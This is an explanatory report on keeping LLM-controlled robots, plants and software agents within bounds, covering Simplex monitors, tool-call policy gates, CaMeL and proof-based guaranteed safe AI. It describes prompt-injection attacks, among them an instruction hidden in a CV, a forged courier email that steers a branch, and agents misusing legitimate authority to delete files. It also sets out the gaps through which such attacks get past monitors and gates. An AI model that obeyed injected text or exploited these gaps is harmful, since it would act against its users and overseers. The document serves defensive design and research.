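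Auto GCAS has rarely had to act because pilots almost never try to crash, whereas an LLM under attack might drive a vehicle to the edge of its envelope many times an hour. Auto GCAS also lets the pilot override it, which is reasonable when the pilot may have information the system lacks, but an LLM with the same power could switch off its protection.

### An LLM steering a small robot

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) tests the idea directly on an LLM. A program sends the model a text prompt with the robot's position and heading, its laser range sensor readings and the distance to the goal. The model returns a short plan that sets the forward speed and turning rate for each of the next few steps. A safety layer then computes the plan's reachable set, meaning every state the robot could enter while following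 the plan, and checks whether the set touches an obstacle.

The layer does not use equations of motion written by an engineer. The team first drove the robot around an empty area for 600 steps and recorded noisy measurements of its commands and movements. For each step of a plan, the program fits a linear formula to these data that predicts the next state from the current state and the command. It then widens the prediction by three allowances:

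next reachable set = linear prediction + noise + worst misfit + gaps in the data.

The team assumes a fixed limit for the noise term. The misfit term covers the largest difference between the formula and the recorded movements. The last term covers states and commands between the recorded ones. It equals half the distance to the nearest data point multiplied by a limit on how sharply the robot's response can change. Suppose the formula predicts that the robot moves 10 cm in a step, and the three terms are 1 cm, 0.5 cm and 0.5 cm. The robot then moves between 8 and 12 cm. If the errors add, the uncertainty after three steps is 6 cm either way, so longer plans need more clear space.

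If the reachable set touches an obstacle, the layer tries to repair the plan. It computes a number that exceeds 1 only when the set and the obstacle do not overlap, and calculates how small changes to each speed and turning rate would affect that number. It then adjusts the commands to increase the number, keeps them within the robot's limits and checks the new plan. If it finds no safe plan within one time step, the robot continues with the previous safe plan, which ends in a stop.

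The theorem is that the robot remains safe whatever plans the LLM generates, provided it starts in a safe state and the layer processes every plan. The proof uses the same induction as the proof for black-box Simplex. At the start, the robot can stay where it is. If it has a safe plan at one step, at the next it either has a new plan that passed the check or continues with the old one.

The team tested the method with a small wheeled robot in two simulated environments and with a small car in a laboratory. The simulated robot had no collisions under any of six combinations of obstacles and plan length. Each check took from 0.04 seconds with three obstacles and three-step plans to 0.22 seconds with five obstacles and ten-step plans. The car also reached its target without hitting the boxes in its way. The team then compared the method with an existing filter that looks only one step ahead,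 using the same LLM. That filter needed less computation, but it had to keep the robot 0.5 m from obstacles instead of 0.1 m and still failed to prevent some collisions.

The checking time matters because the robot keeps moving. At 0.5 m/s it covers 11 cm during the slowest check. The LLM was slower still. Limits on the commercial service allowed about 1.5 plans per second, so the robot could travel a third of a metre between plans. A plan of several steps gives the robot steps to follow until the next plan arrives.

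The LLM was GPT-4o, which is several generations old by the end of 2026. The theorem would apply equally to a newer model, because it doesn't depend on the quality of the plans. A better model should need fewer repairs and reach the goal more often. The safety layer can stop a bad plan, but it can't ensure that the robot does anything useful. GPT-4o sometimes failed to plan at all when the researchers reworded the prompt, and they had to specify a minimum speed of 0.1 m/s because the model otherwise tended to return zero.

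The tests had no collisions, but this adds little to the proof because they largely met the proof's assumptions. The obstacles stood still, and in the laboratory ten cameras tracked the car's position precisely. The table lists the main assumptions and a situation that would violate each one.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles stay still during a run | A plan that passed the check must remain safe | A person steps into the robot's path |
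| The robot senses every obstacle at once | The check must use the real positions | A glass door, or a child behind a sofa |
| Noise stays within a known limit | The reachable set must contain every real movement | Wheels slipping on a wet floor |
| The data reflect how sharply the robot's response can change | The allowance for gaps must be large enough | A turn much tighter than any in the recordings |
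| The robot moves the same way everywhere | Data from an empty area must apply elsewhere | A carpet or a slope |
| The robot can always stop and stay stopped | There must be a safe plan at the start and a safe end to every plan | A drone, or a cart on a hill |

Some of these assumptions are easier to relax than others. Hafez and colleagues point out that a sensor with limited range can be enough if it reaches far enough for the robot's top speed and braking distance, and that other reachability methods can handle moving obstacles. But no controller can prevent every collision with people who may walk into a stationary robot, so a realistic guarantee would be that the robot has stopped before any contact.

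To save time, the published algorithm computes reachable sets only when an obstacle is within a chosen distance. The theorem requires a check at every step, so this distance must be greater than the longest distance the robot could need to stop. For the robot in the braking example, 0.2 m would be too small.

Zheng and colleagues propose giving large models less authority than this. In their 2026 design, the models help describe the surroundings, interpret the task and suggest plans, but do not directly control the vehicle. A Simplex monitor intervenes at thresholds determined by testing. The extra layer does not change the induction, but it should make interventions rarer. The guarantee would weaken, however, if the monitor relied on the model's description of the surroundings, as with any check that depends on a network.

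### Systems that cannot stop

The usual objection to Simplex is that many systems have no safe state to retreat to. A robot can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a chemical reactor whose contents give off heat can become dangerous if no one acts. If no fallback exists, the induction has no base case.

Control engineers reply that a fallback can end in any pattern of behaviour the system can safely continue, not only at rest. Hobbs and colleagues mention circles in the air for fixed-wing aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft. They work out the orbital case for a small craft near a larger one. With its engine off, the small craft can repeatedly trace an ellipse around the larger one, and if the ellipse is wide enough, the two never come too close. A monitor can let an LLM steer as long as the craft can still reach such an ellipse. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of fast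 aircraft fly in circles that do not intersect, which gives people time to intervene.

This answers much of the objection, but a fallback meant to keep a vehicle safe forever may do so only for a while. An aircraft burns fuel as it circles, so its envelope must exclude states without enough fuel to reach a runway, and the fallback must eventually include a landing. The pull-up in Auto GCAS has the same limit. It could not have landed the aircraft in 2016, so the student's survival also depended on the student waking up. Safe patterns can also be fragile. Hobbs and colleagues note that a tiny disturbance can push a vehicle off an exact orbit, so the fallback needs a controller that steers the vehicle back or a margin around the orbit.

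Designers can also keep the system out of states from which the fallback would fail. The envelope excludes these states by definition, and the monitor blocks any command that would leave the envelope. An autonomous aircraft, for example, could stay within gliding distance of a landing site, though this would rule out many useful routes. The strategy fails when the task requires passing through a state from which the fallback would fail. Halfway through an operation on an artery, a surgical robot may have no safe option except to finish. A simple fallback cannot bound the robot at that point, because the fallback would have to be competent at surgery.

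### Safety decisions in industrial plants

Many industrial plants separate ordinary control from protection. One set of computers runs the process, and an independent safety system with its own sensors shuts equipment down when a quantity such as pressure passes a limit. An LLM could in principle replace part of the ordinary control without changing the safety system.

In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in total, write that LLMs and similar AI "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently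 and can mislead operators by inventing plausible but false information. The guidance is voluntary, and by "safety" it means physical safety only.

An independent safety system satisfies that sentence if it, not the LLM, decides when to shut the plant down. The agencies recommend similar safeguards, including mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual control, and thresholds for doing so. But they also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before anyone notices. A Simplex system that lets an LLM run a process unattended would satisfy their statement about safety decisions but go against this advice.

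The safety system must also be separate from the LLM. If the LLM can change a pressure limit, disable a sensor or put the safety system into maintenance mode, the safety system no longer bounds it. The agencies warn that attackers may manipulate AI systems to bypass functional safety measures. They prefer designs that send data out of the plant's control network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. Such designs remove many of the ways an AI could interfere with the safety system, but they also rule out using the LLM as a controller.

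A further problem is that physical safety systems sometimes fail. Suppose one fails to act once in every thousand times it is needed. If ordinary control pushes the process past a limit once every ten years, the plant can expect an unprotected event about once in 10,000 years. If an LLM does so once a week, the plant can expect one about every 19 years, assuming the failures are independent. The proof of a Simplex design omits this effect because it treats the monitor and fallback as perfect. Hobbs and colleagues accordingly regard run time assurance as an addition to some confidence in the main controller, not a replacement for it. An engineer can reduce the problem by placing ordinary limits between the LLM and the equipment, so that the safety system rarely has to act.

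No shutdown system addresses the agencies' concern about false information, because an operator can act on bad advice without sending a command through the monitor. In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) note that an LLM can correctly identify a loss of cooling in a reactor and still recommend a step that violates procedure or relies on a faulty flow measurement. Their program checks the recommended action against the evidence, the system's authority, the plant's procedures and a simulation of the consequences, and rejects it if it fails any of these tests. When the evidence is poor, the program accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as recommendations. They cite Simplex as a precedent but present their program as a way to evaluate advice before deployment. It lacks Simplex's formal guarantees, and a plant that used it would still need its own certified protection.

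## The security engineers' case: check every tool call outside the model

The checks on a robot rely on braking distances and equations of motion, which don't apply to a refund or an email. But a software agent's model, like the robot's, acts only through other programs. Security engineers therefore treat the model like a program from an unknown author. It may compute anything, but it can reach files, networks and money only by calling tools, and a trusted component outside the model checks every call.

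In a January 2026 essay, Brooker calls this component a box, meaning "a strong, deterministic, exact, layer of control outside the agent". Companies use agents because agents can find ways around problems that nobody anticipated. Prompts and training meant to keep an agent from considering certain actions work against that flexibility, and an agent that is good at getting around obstacles may get around them too. A limit on tool calls restricts what the agent can do without restricting its reasoning.

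Such limits are also useful when no one is trying to deceive the model. Brooker (2026), in *Music To Build Agents By*, writes that the most common problem is an agent that keeps working when it should have stopped, like the enchanted broom in Goethe's poem that goes on fetching water after the basin is full. On this view, limits become more important as models take on longer tasks.

### Why the model cannot enforce the rules itself

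In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued against relying on measures such as instructing the shop's model to ignore commands in customers' emails. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, an NCSC technical director, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. The attacker types a database command into a web form. A vulnerable program pastes the text into its own command, and the database runs both. Sending the command and the data separately prevents this, because the database then never interprets the data as a command.

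An LLM does not separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions and a customer's email as one sequence of tokens. A job applicant can therefore hide an instruction in a CV to approve the application, and the recruiter's model may follow it. Developers can train models to resist such instructions, or mark the text as data, but David C thinks it very possible that these measures will never remove the risk completely.

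Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if someone who lacks its privileges can trick it into using them on that person's behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and concludes that designs should focus more on deterministic, non-LLM safeguards that limit what the system can do. The developer should assume that anyone whose text reaches the model may be able to use its tools. David C takes one simple rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that a developer should reduce the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, the shop's assistant could request a refund on a customer's orders while reading that customer's email, but it could not look up anyone else's orders.

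David C is more cautious than Brooker. David C presents safeguards as a way to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and suggests not using an LLM where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

### The reference monitor

The design is much older than language models. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports an expert panel's conclusions on the problem. The panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who can run any program. Barriers around the computer do not stop someone already inside. Testing did not help much either. Teams of hired attackers had succeeded in every known attempt, and a failed attempt would still have left it unknown whether the system was secure.

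The panel recommended a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells. As with the shop's refund gate, the guarantee holds for any program. The guarantee requires that nobody can tamper with the monitor, that every access passes through it (complete mediation), and that it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

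Anderson describes a Honeywell computer system that failed these requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but to read or write a file, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with that check switched off. The operating system was therefore part of the security mechanism, and with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse.

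An agent's tools can create the same problem. If a refund tool accepts any account number and has access to the whole payment system, a gate that checks only whether the agent may call the tool won't stop a refund to the wrong account. Brooker therefore requires tools that an agent cannot use to cause unexpected side effects.

A reference monitor also does not check everything. Anderson assumes that the system has correctly identified each user. The table can show that a clerk may write to a ledger, but not whether the clerk's entries are true.

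### A refund request at the gate

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Brooker's employer, sells a gate of this kind as part of AgentCore, its platform for running agents. The gate left its trial phase on 3 March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Its rules are written in Cedar, a language AWS designed for specifying who may do what. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how the gate handles a tool call.

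Suppose the shop's assistant proposes a refund of $120 for order 7731. The agent runs in an environment whose network settings let it send data only to a gateway, so the gateway receives the request. It reads the name of the tool and the arguments, here an order number and an amount. The model chose these arguments, so the gate treats them as untrusted. The user's identity comes instead from a signed token that the model cannot alter. The policy engine then evaluates the rules on the whole request r:

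allow(r) ⇔ at least one permit rule matches r, and no forbid rule matches r.

If no rule mentions refunds, the engine refuses the request by default. The gateway passes only allowed requests to the refund tool, which pays the money. AWS also hides from the model any tool that the rules would always deny.

Cedar has no loops and cannot store anything, so evaluation is fast and always finishes. These restrictions also make the rules easier to analyse. AWS's software translates the rules into logical formulas and proves facts about every possible request. It can detect a rule that never permits anything because it requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member.

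The software can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except on limited editions. Someone then narrows the exception to limited editions in quantities above 200. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old rule denied, even though the added condition looks like a restriction. The software reports that the new version is more permissive.

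### Twenty refunds of $499

Brooker's essay gives a refund rule in prose: a refund may not exceed the original purchase price, and each order may have only one. If order i cost pᵢ, then whatever the model does,

total refunds ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ,

and no customer gets back more than they paid. This bound is exact but loose, since a manipulated agent could still refund everything the shop has ever sold. A careful shop would add a daily limit.

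The Cedar code in the same essay enforces a different rule, which permits a refund if the user is the designated refund agent and the amount is below $500. Twenty refunds of $499 would all satisfy that rule and together cost the shop $9,980. The rule does not mention the order, so all twenty could be for the same $20 toy. Brooker probably meant the code only to illustrate the language, but like a daily cap without a running total, it does not limit how much the agent refunds overall.

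Cedar alone cannot prevent repeated refunds, because it gives identical requests identical answers. The shop also needs a record of which orders it has already refunded, and the safest place for it is probably the order database. In a single transaction, the refund tool can look up the price, check that nobody has refunded the order, mark it as refunded and record the payment to be made. The price must come from the database, since a manipulated model could supply a false one.

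The gate can also keep a history. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a language AWS released for this purpose. Its engine logs the agent's requests and their results. When a new request arrives, the engine computes a value from the log, such as the total transferred in the last hour, and passes it to Cedar as another fact about the request.

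A running total can still fail if requests overlap. In AWS's example, an agent with a $5,000 cap sends three $2,000 transfers at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all $6,000, because none has completed when each request is checked. A rule that adds up requests counts $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and denies the third. This second rule enforces the cap but is stricter than necessary, because a transfer that passes the check and then fails at the bank still counts toward the cap.

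The total may also cover less than the shop expects. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the history belongs to one session, that the caller supplies the session's identifier, and that no condition can look back more than 24 hours. Suppose the shop allows $1,000 of refunds per session and starts a session for each conversation. Someone who opens ten conversations can collect $10,000. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that such a limit is not a security control against a caller who can start new sessions. A rule allowing one refund per order would have the same gap, and even within a single session it would not count a refund made two days earlier.

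Rules about history also can't be formally analyzed the way ordinary Cedar rules can. And they add the log to the trusted base, so its timestamps must be correct and its entries must be impossible to forge or delete.

### Rules for code, household robots and cars

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) extends this approach to agents that write code, control robots or drive. An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a list of predicates and an enforcement action. The trigger is an event, such as an action the agent is about to take or a change in its surroundings. The predicates are tests in ordinary code. If the event occurs and every predicate is true, the program carries out the enforcement action.

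One rule for a household robot has the trigger "pour", a predicate that is true if the target is not on a list of things that may get wet, and the enforcement action "stop". Someone tells the robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The robot fills the mug and finds the laptop, but the rule stops it before it pours. Houseplants are on the list, so the robot can still water them.

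An enforcement action can also ask the user for approval, run a predefined action or send the problem back to an LLM for another attempt. If an LLM chooses the replacement action, the rule may make a safe outcome more likely but cannot guarantee one. When no rule applies, AgentSpec lets the action proceed, so a forgotten rule can let a dangerous action through. Cedar blocks any action that no rule permits, so a forgotten permission blocks a harmless one.

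Wang and colleagues tested the code rules on 750 risky prompts of 25 types. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories, totaling 58 programs, the agent had not written the flaw the prompt asked for. The rules flagged 91% of the remaining programs. Most of the others they missed had side channels, which leak information through things like running time; the rules flagged only 3 of 25 such programs. People who inspected the flagged programs judged about one in six harmless.

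The robot rules did better on their benchmark. The agent completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category without the rules and none in any of the ten categories with them, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, such as entering an intersection on a red light, the car obeyed the law in every run. Evaluating the predicates took less than three milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a code agent's whole run.

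These results show that short rules can express many useful limits. They are weaker evidence about dangers nobody has listed, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the tests. Some predicates are also only approximate. For example, a predicate may detect file deletion by searching a program's text for a known command, but a program can delete files in many other ways.

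### Tracking where a value came from

A gate that checks only a call's arguments cannot determine who chose them. Suppose an employee asks the shop's assistant to forward a complaint to the address in the courier's latest email. If that email contains a prompt injection, the model may send the complaint to a stranger, and the call will look like any other request to send an email.

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, addressed this problem with CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's proposal to use two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that a planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never an email or a web page. From these it writes a program. For the courier request, the program might be:

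```
complaint = get_complaint(7731)
mail = latest_email("courier")
address = ask_reader("Which address does this give?", mail)
send_email(to=address, body=complaint)
```

The function `ask_reader` calls a quarantined model, which can read the email but has no tools. Ordinary code, called the interpreter, runs the program line by line. Text in the email can change the value of `address`, but it cannot add a refund, because the planning model wrote the program without reading the email.

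The stranger's address could still end up in the last line, so the interpreter also attaches a label to every value. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. They record where the value came from and who may read it. A value y computed from x₁, …, xₙ inherits all the sources of its inputs, and only someone who may read every input may read y:

sources(y) = sources(x₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(xₙ)

readers(y) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

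The quarantined model's answers must follow the same rule. Otherwise, an attacker could use that model to pass off a malicious value as a trusted one, as *SPA* (2026) notes in describing a later system of this kind.

Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels of its arguments against a policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives a typical one: data may leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. If only the customer, the shop and its courier may read the complaint, the interpreter blocks any email containing it to anyone else, even if the courier's message included that person's address.

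This technique is called information-flow control, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces it to work by Denning in 1976. Its labels tend to become more restrictive as a program combines data. Suppose only Ana and the shop may read one complaint, and only Ben and the shop may read another. Then only the shop may read a summary of both, even if the summary contains nothing private. In a long task, most values can acquire so many restrictions that the labels stop being useful, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion.

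### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated offices, banks, chat groups and travel agencies, where attackers have planted instructions in the data. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL originally solved 77% of these tasks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) has since compared several defences on 15 open-weight models, most of them small, and tested each defence against 13,935 attacks.

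| Defence | What the agent's model writes for the gate | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | A list of permitted calls | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned calls | 435 | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A plan and limits on arguments | 214 | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
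| CapLite | A plan that fixed rules must approve | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, ordinary code enforces limits that the agent's own model wrote, so when the model writes bad limits, attacks get through. People write CaMeL's security policies, and if the model writes a bad program, the program usually just fails to run. With one model, this happened in 68% of runs, which helps explain why CaMeL completed so few tasks.

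Xu and colleagues' CapLite design limits the model further. Before the agent reads any outside data, CapLite fixes the list of actions that change something. Ordinary code then allows each action only if every value that decides whom or what it affects, such as a recipient or an amount, appears in the user's request. If a user asks the agent to pay an invoice without stating the amount, CapLite has to ask for confirmation.

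CaMeL reduces task success less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a benchmark of professional tasks in which several agents work together. It lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Some of the drop comes from CaMeL's design, because the planning model must write code to handle a tool's results before seeing any. The researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format to make this practical.

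CaMeL may still be useful for the strongest models, because its guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has tried and so does not depend on how often attacks succeed in a test. In a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, compared with 1.5% for Fable 5 and 36.1% for the older GPT-4.1. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and that attackers who adapt to the model have had some success against every frontier model tested. Zero in 949 is also compatible with a true rate of 0.4%, which would mean 40 successes in 10,000 similar attempts.

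Separating the two models is not always enough without policies on the data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that when CaMeL ran without these policies, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. In contrast, *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that CaMeL withstood all 105 AgentDojo attacks tested, even without policies. Results therefore depend heavily on the models and attacks in the test.

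### Wrong actions that the rules permit

CaMeL prevents outside text from adding steps to the program, but that text can still affect which steps run. Suppose the planning model writes "if the courier confirms that the parcel is lost, refund the order; otherwise, apologise". A forged email that appears to come from the courier then causes a refund. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a violation, because the refund was already in the plan. Their main result is that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one protected agent passes outside text to another as an instruction.

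A user can also give a document's author control of an agent by asking it to read the document and do whatever it says. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes two tests in which CaMeL's planning model responded to such a request by writing a program that could carry out arbitrary instructions from a file. CaMeL's threat model excludes a similar case. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies other gaps, including that CaMeL trusts the initial prompt and could leak secrets through side channels such as timing.

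Even in simpler systems, a permitted action can be wrong. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), a monitor limited a file-management agent to deleting files within a stated scope. The agent deleted nothing outside that scope in 1,350 trials. But in 31 of 42 trials in which an attacker tried to misuse the agent's legitimate authority, the agent deleted files inside the scope. The monitor allowed these deletions because its rule covered only the scope, not which files within it the user wanted to delete.

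Proving the gate correct does not solve this problem. *Agenra* (2026) describes a gate whose core functions carry machine-checked proofs. But if the rule is to send a document to the address in the company directory, and an attacker has changed the directory, the gate will correctly approve the attacker's address. It also cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down.

A second check that uses a different kind of information can catch some of these errors. *ConfGuard*, which covers agents that plan machine maintenance, tests whether the values in a tool call are physically consistent with a calibrated model of the machine, so it can reject an impossible value even from a trusted source. CaMeL's labels would miss that value but could block a plausible one from an attacker, and an engineer can run both checks. Most such gates judge one action at a time. Dantas and colleagues find that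 the guarantees of runtime monitors cover only single steps or short sequences, so a series of individually permitted actions can together cause harm.

An agent's text is harder to control than its actions. CapLite's guarantee, for example, excludes the body of an email and the agent's final answer to the user. Misleading text can also undermine gates that require a person's approval. If the model writes the explanation, it can describe a payment to a stranger as a routine refund, so the gate should display the recipient and amount directly from the call.

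A designer can treat the reply to the user as another tool call, and SPA checks the labels on each item before displaying it. This check can stop the shop's assistant from showing one customer's address to another. It cannot establish that the reply is true, so the assistant could issue only refunds that the rules allow and still wrongly tell a customer that the deadline for claiming one has passed.

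## The case for proofs against a model of the world

A gate on tool calls can keep every refund under the cap and still let one person with forty accounts defraud the shop. Some researchers want to close this gap by checking an action's consequences as well as the action itself. Before an action takes effect, the AI would have to supply a proof that the results are acceptable in an explicit mathematical model of the world, and ordinary code would check the proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues call this family of designs guaranteed safe AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024).

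Proofs appeal most when an AI is more capable than the people who oversee it. Tegmark and Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that even such an AI cannot prove a false theorem, so people can rely on its proofs without trusting its motives. They build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in his 1998 thesis. Under that scheme, a program comes with a proof that it will obey certain rules when it runs. Tegmark and Omohundro extend this to physical actions by proposing secure hardware, built into machines such as drones and DNA synthesizers, that would prevent them from operating without a valid proof of safety.

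### The three parts

A world model describes mathematically what could happen after each action. A safety specification defines, in the model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier establishes that a proposed action meets the specification in the model. In a simple version, engineers choose a set M of models that they consider possible and a largest tolerable probability δ. The verifier then passes action a in state s only if there is a proof that

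Pr(harm | s, a) ≤ δ in every model in M,

where "harm" means any outcome the specification rules out.

This formula handles uncertainty in two ways. If engineers know how often a valve sticks, each model can include that probability. If they have no reliable frequencies, M can include every possibility, and the proof must hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the second way, so the model would include the actions a person might take without predicting which one they will choose.

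Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | A level in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, 0–5 | No model, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: probabilistic models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification, 0–7 | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people want, in every context |
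| Verifier, 0–10 | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof that people can read |

They regard only verifiers at level 8 or above as strong enough. A level 8 verifier may not have covered every case, but it can calculate how much is left to cover.

A high level for one part can mean a lower level for another. The proof about the shop's refund cap holds whatever customers do, which puts it at or near level 5 for the world model. But the cap is a limited property, so the proof is only at level 3 for the specification. To prove that nobody defrauds the shop, an engineer would need a model of customers and couriers, which would probably be at a much lower level.

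### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose an LLM runs part of a water plant, and the level in one tank must never exceed 200 cm. The gauge reads 118 cm and can be wrong by 2 cm. Inflow raises the level by anywhere from 0 to 3 cm per minute, and an open drain lowers it by 4 cm per minute. The LLM proposes to shut the drain for 20 minutes so that workers can clean a pipe, then open it and leave it open.

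With the plan, the LLM sends a list of numbers b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on, where bₖ is an upper limit on the level after k minutes. Let uₖ be the amount by which the drain lowers the level in the next minute, either 0 or 4 cm. The verifier tests three conditions:

b₀ ≥ 118 + 2

bₖ₊₁ ≥ bₖ + 3 − uₖ

bₖ ≤ 200.

One list that passes starts at 120, rises by 3 each minute until it reaches 180, and then stays there. It can stay at 180 forever because the open drain removes water faster than the inlet can supply it. By induction, the water level never exceeds the numbers on the list, whatever the inflow within its range.

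If the LLM proposed to shut the drain for 30 minutes, the limit would have to reach 120 + 90 = 210 cm. No list could pass, so the verifier would reject the plan. But the tank would overflow only if the inflow averaged more than 2.67 cm per minute over the half hour. If good records showed that this happens less than once in a million such periods, engineers could put that probability in the model and choose a δ that permits the plan.

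The example resembles control engineers' use of reachable sets to protect a robot from obstacles, which is a well-developed instance of the same idea. Guaranteed safe AI extends the idea to other kinds of models and harms, and lets the AI find the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that compares the model with what actually happens. If the gauge reading rises 8 cm in a minute, an inflow of 3 cm and a gauge error of 2 cm in each reading cannot explain the rise, so the model must be wrong, and a backup system takes over. Opening the drain might not be enough, because the drain can keep up only with an inflow below 4 cm per minute. The backup should therefore take an action that depends on weaker assumptions, such as closing the inlet.

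### Finding a proof and checking it

A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an assumption or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A checker needs to test each line only once, but whoever looks for the proof has to choose the lines. If there are ten plausible choices for each line, a search for a thirty-line proof covers 10³⁰ possibilities, while checking one proof takes thirty steps. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker can be written by humans in a few hundred lines of code. The AI that found the proof, however large, therefore doesn't need to be part of the trusted base.

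For one tank, writing the list is almost as easy as checking it. For dozens of connected tanks with pumps that respond nonlinearly, someone must find a formula that limits all the levels at once. In the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann proposes that a neural network learn such a formula, which engineers call a neural certificate. A checker must still confirm that the formula works in every state the plant can reach. This is a network verification problem, which becomes difficult for large networks, so the approach helps if the certificate can be much smaller than the AI.

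A proof checker establishes only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Ammann expects that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit.

### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out in 2024 to build the whole system. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that it originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proofs.

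The plan had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, an AI trained to use them, and applications to physical systems. ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for a first phase of applications and planned £8.4 million for a second. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine teams received funding for this work.

ARIA then changed direction twice. In November 2025 it cancelled the work on a specialised AI and moved the £18 million for it to the tools. Dalrymple, then the director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so the necessary abilities would probably arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA later dropped the second phase of physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. It judged the need there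 more urgent, partly because it had wrongly expected that high-risk models might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The physical projects from the first phase are continuing. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now testing applications with companies. ARIA has also given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can write proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

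ARIA describes models, tools and funded projects, but no working plant where each of an AI's actions comes with a proof. Ammann's best evidence comes from an older programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. The programme's formally verified software, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence that proofs can make software much harder to break into, but weaker evidence that they can bound what an AI does to a physical process.

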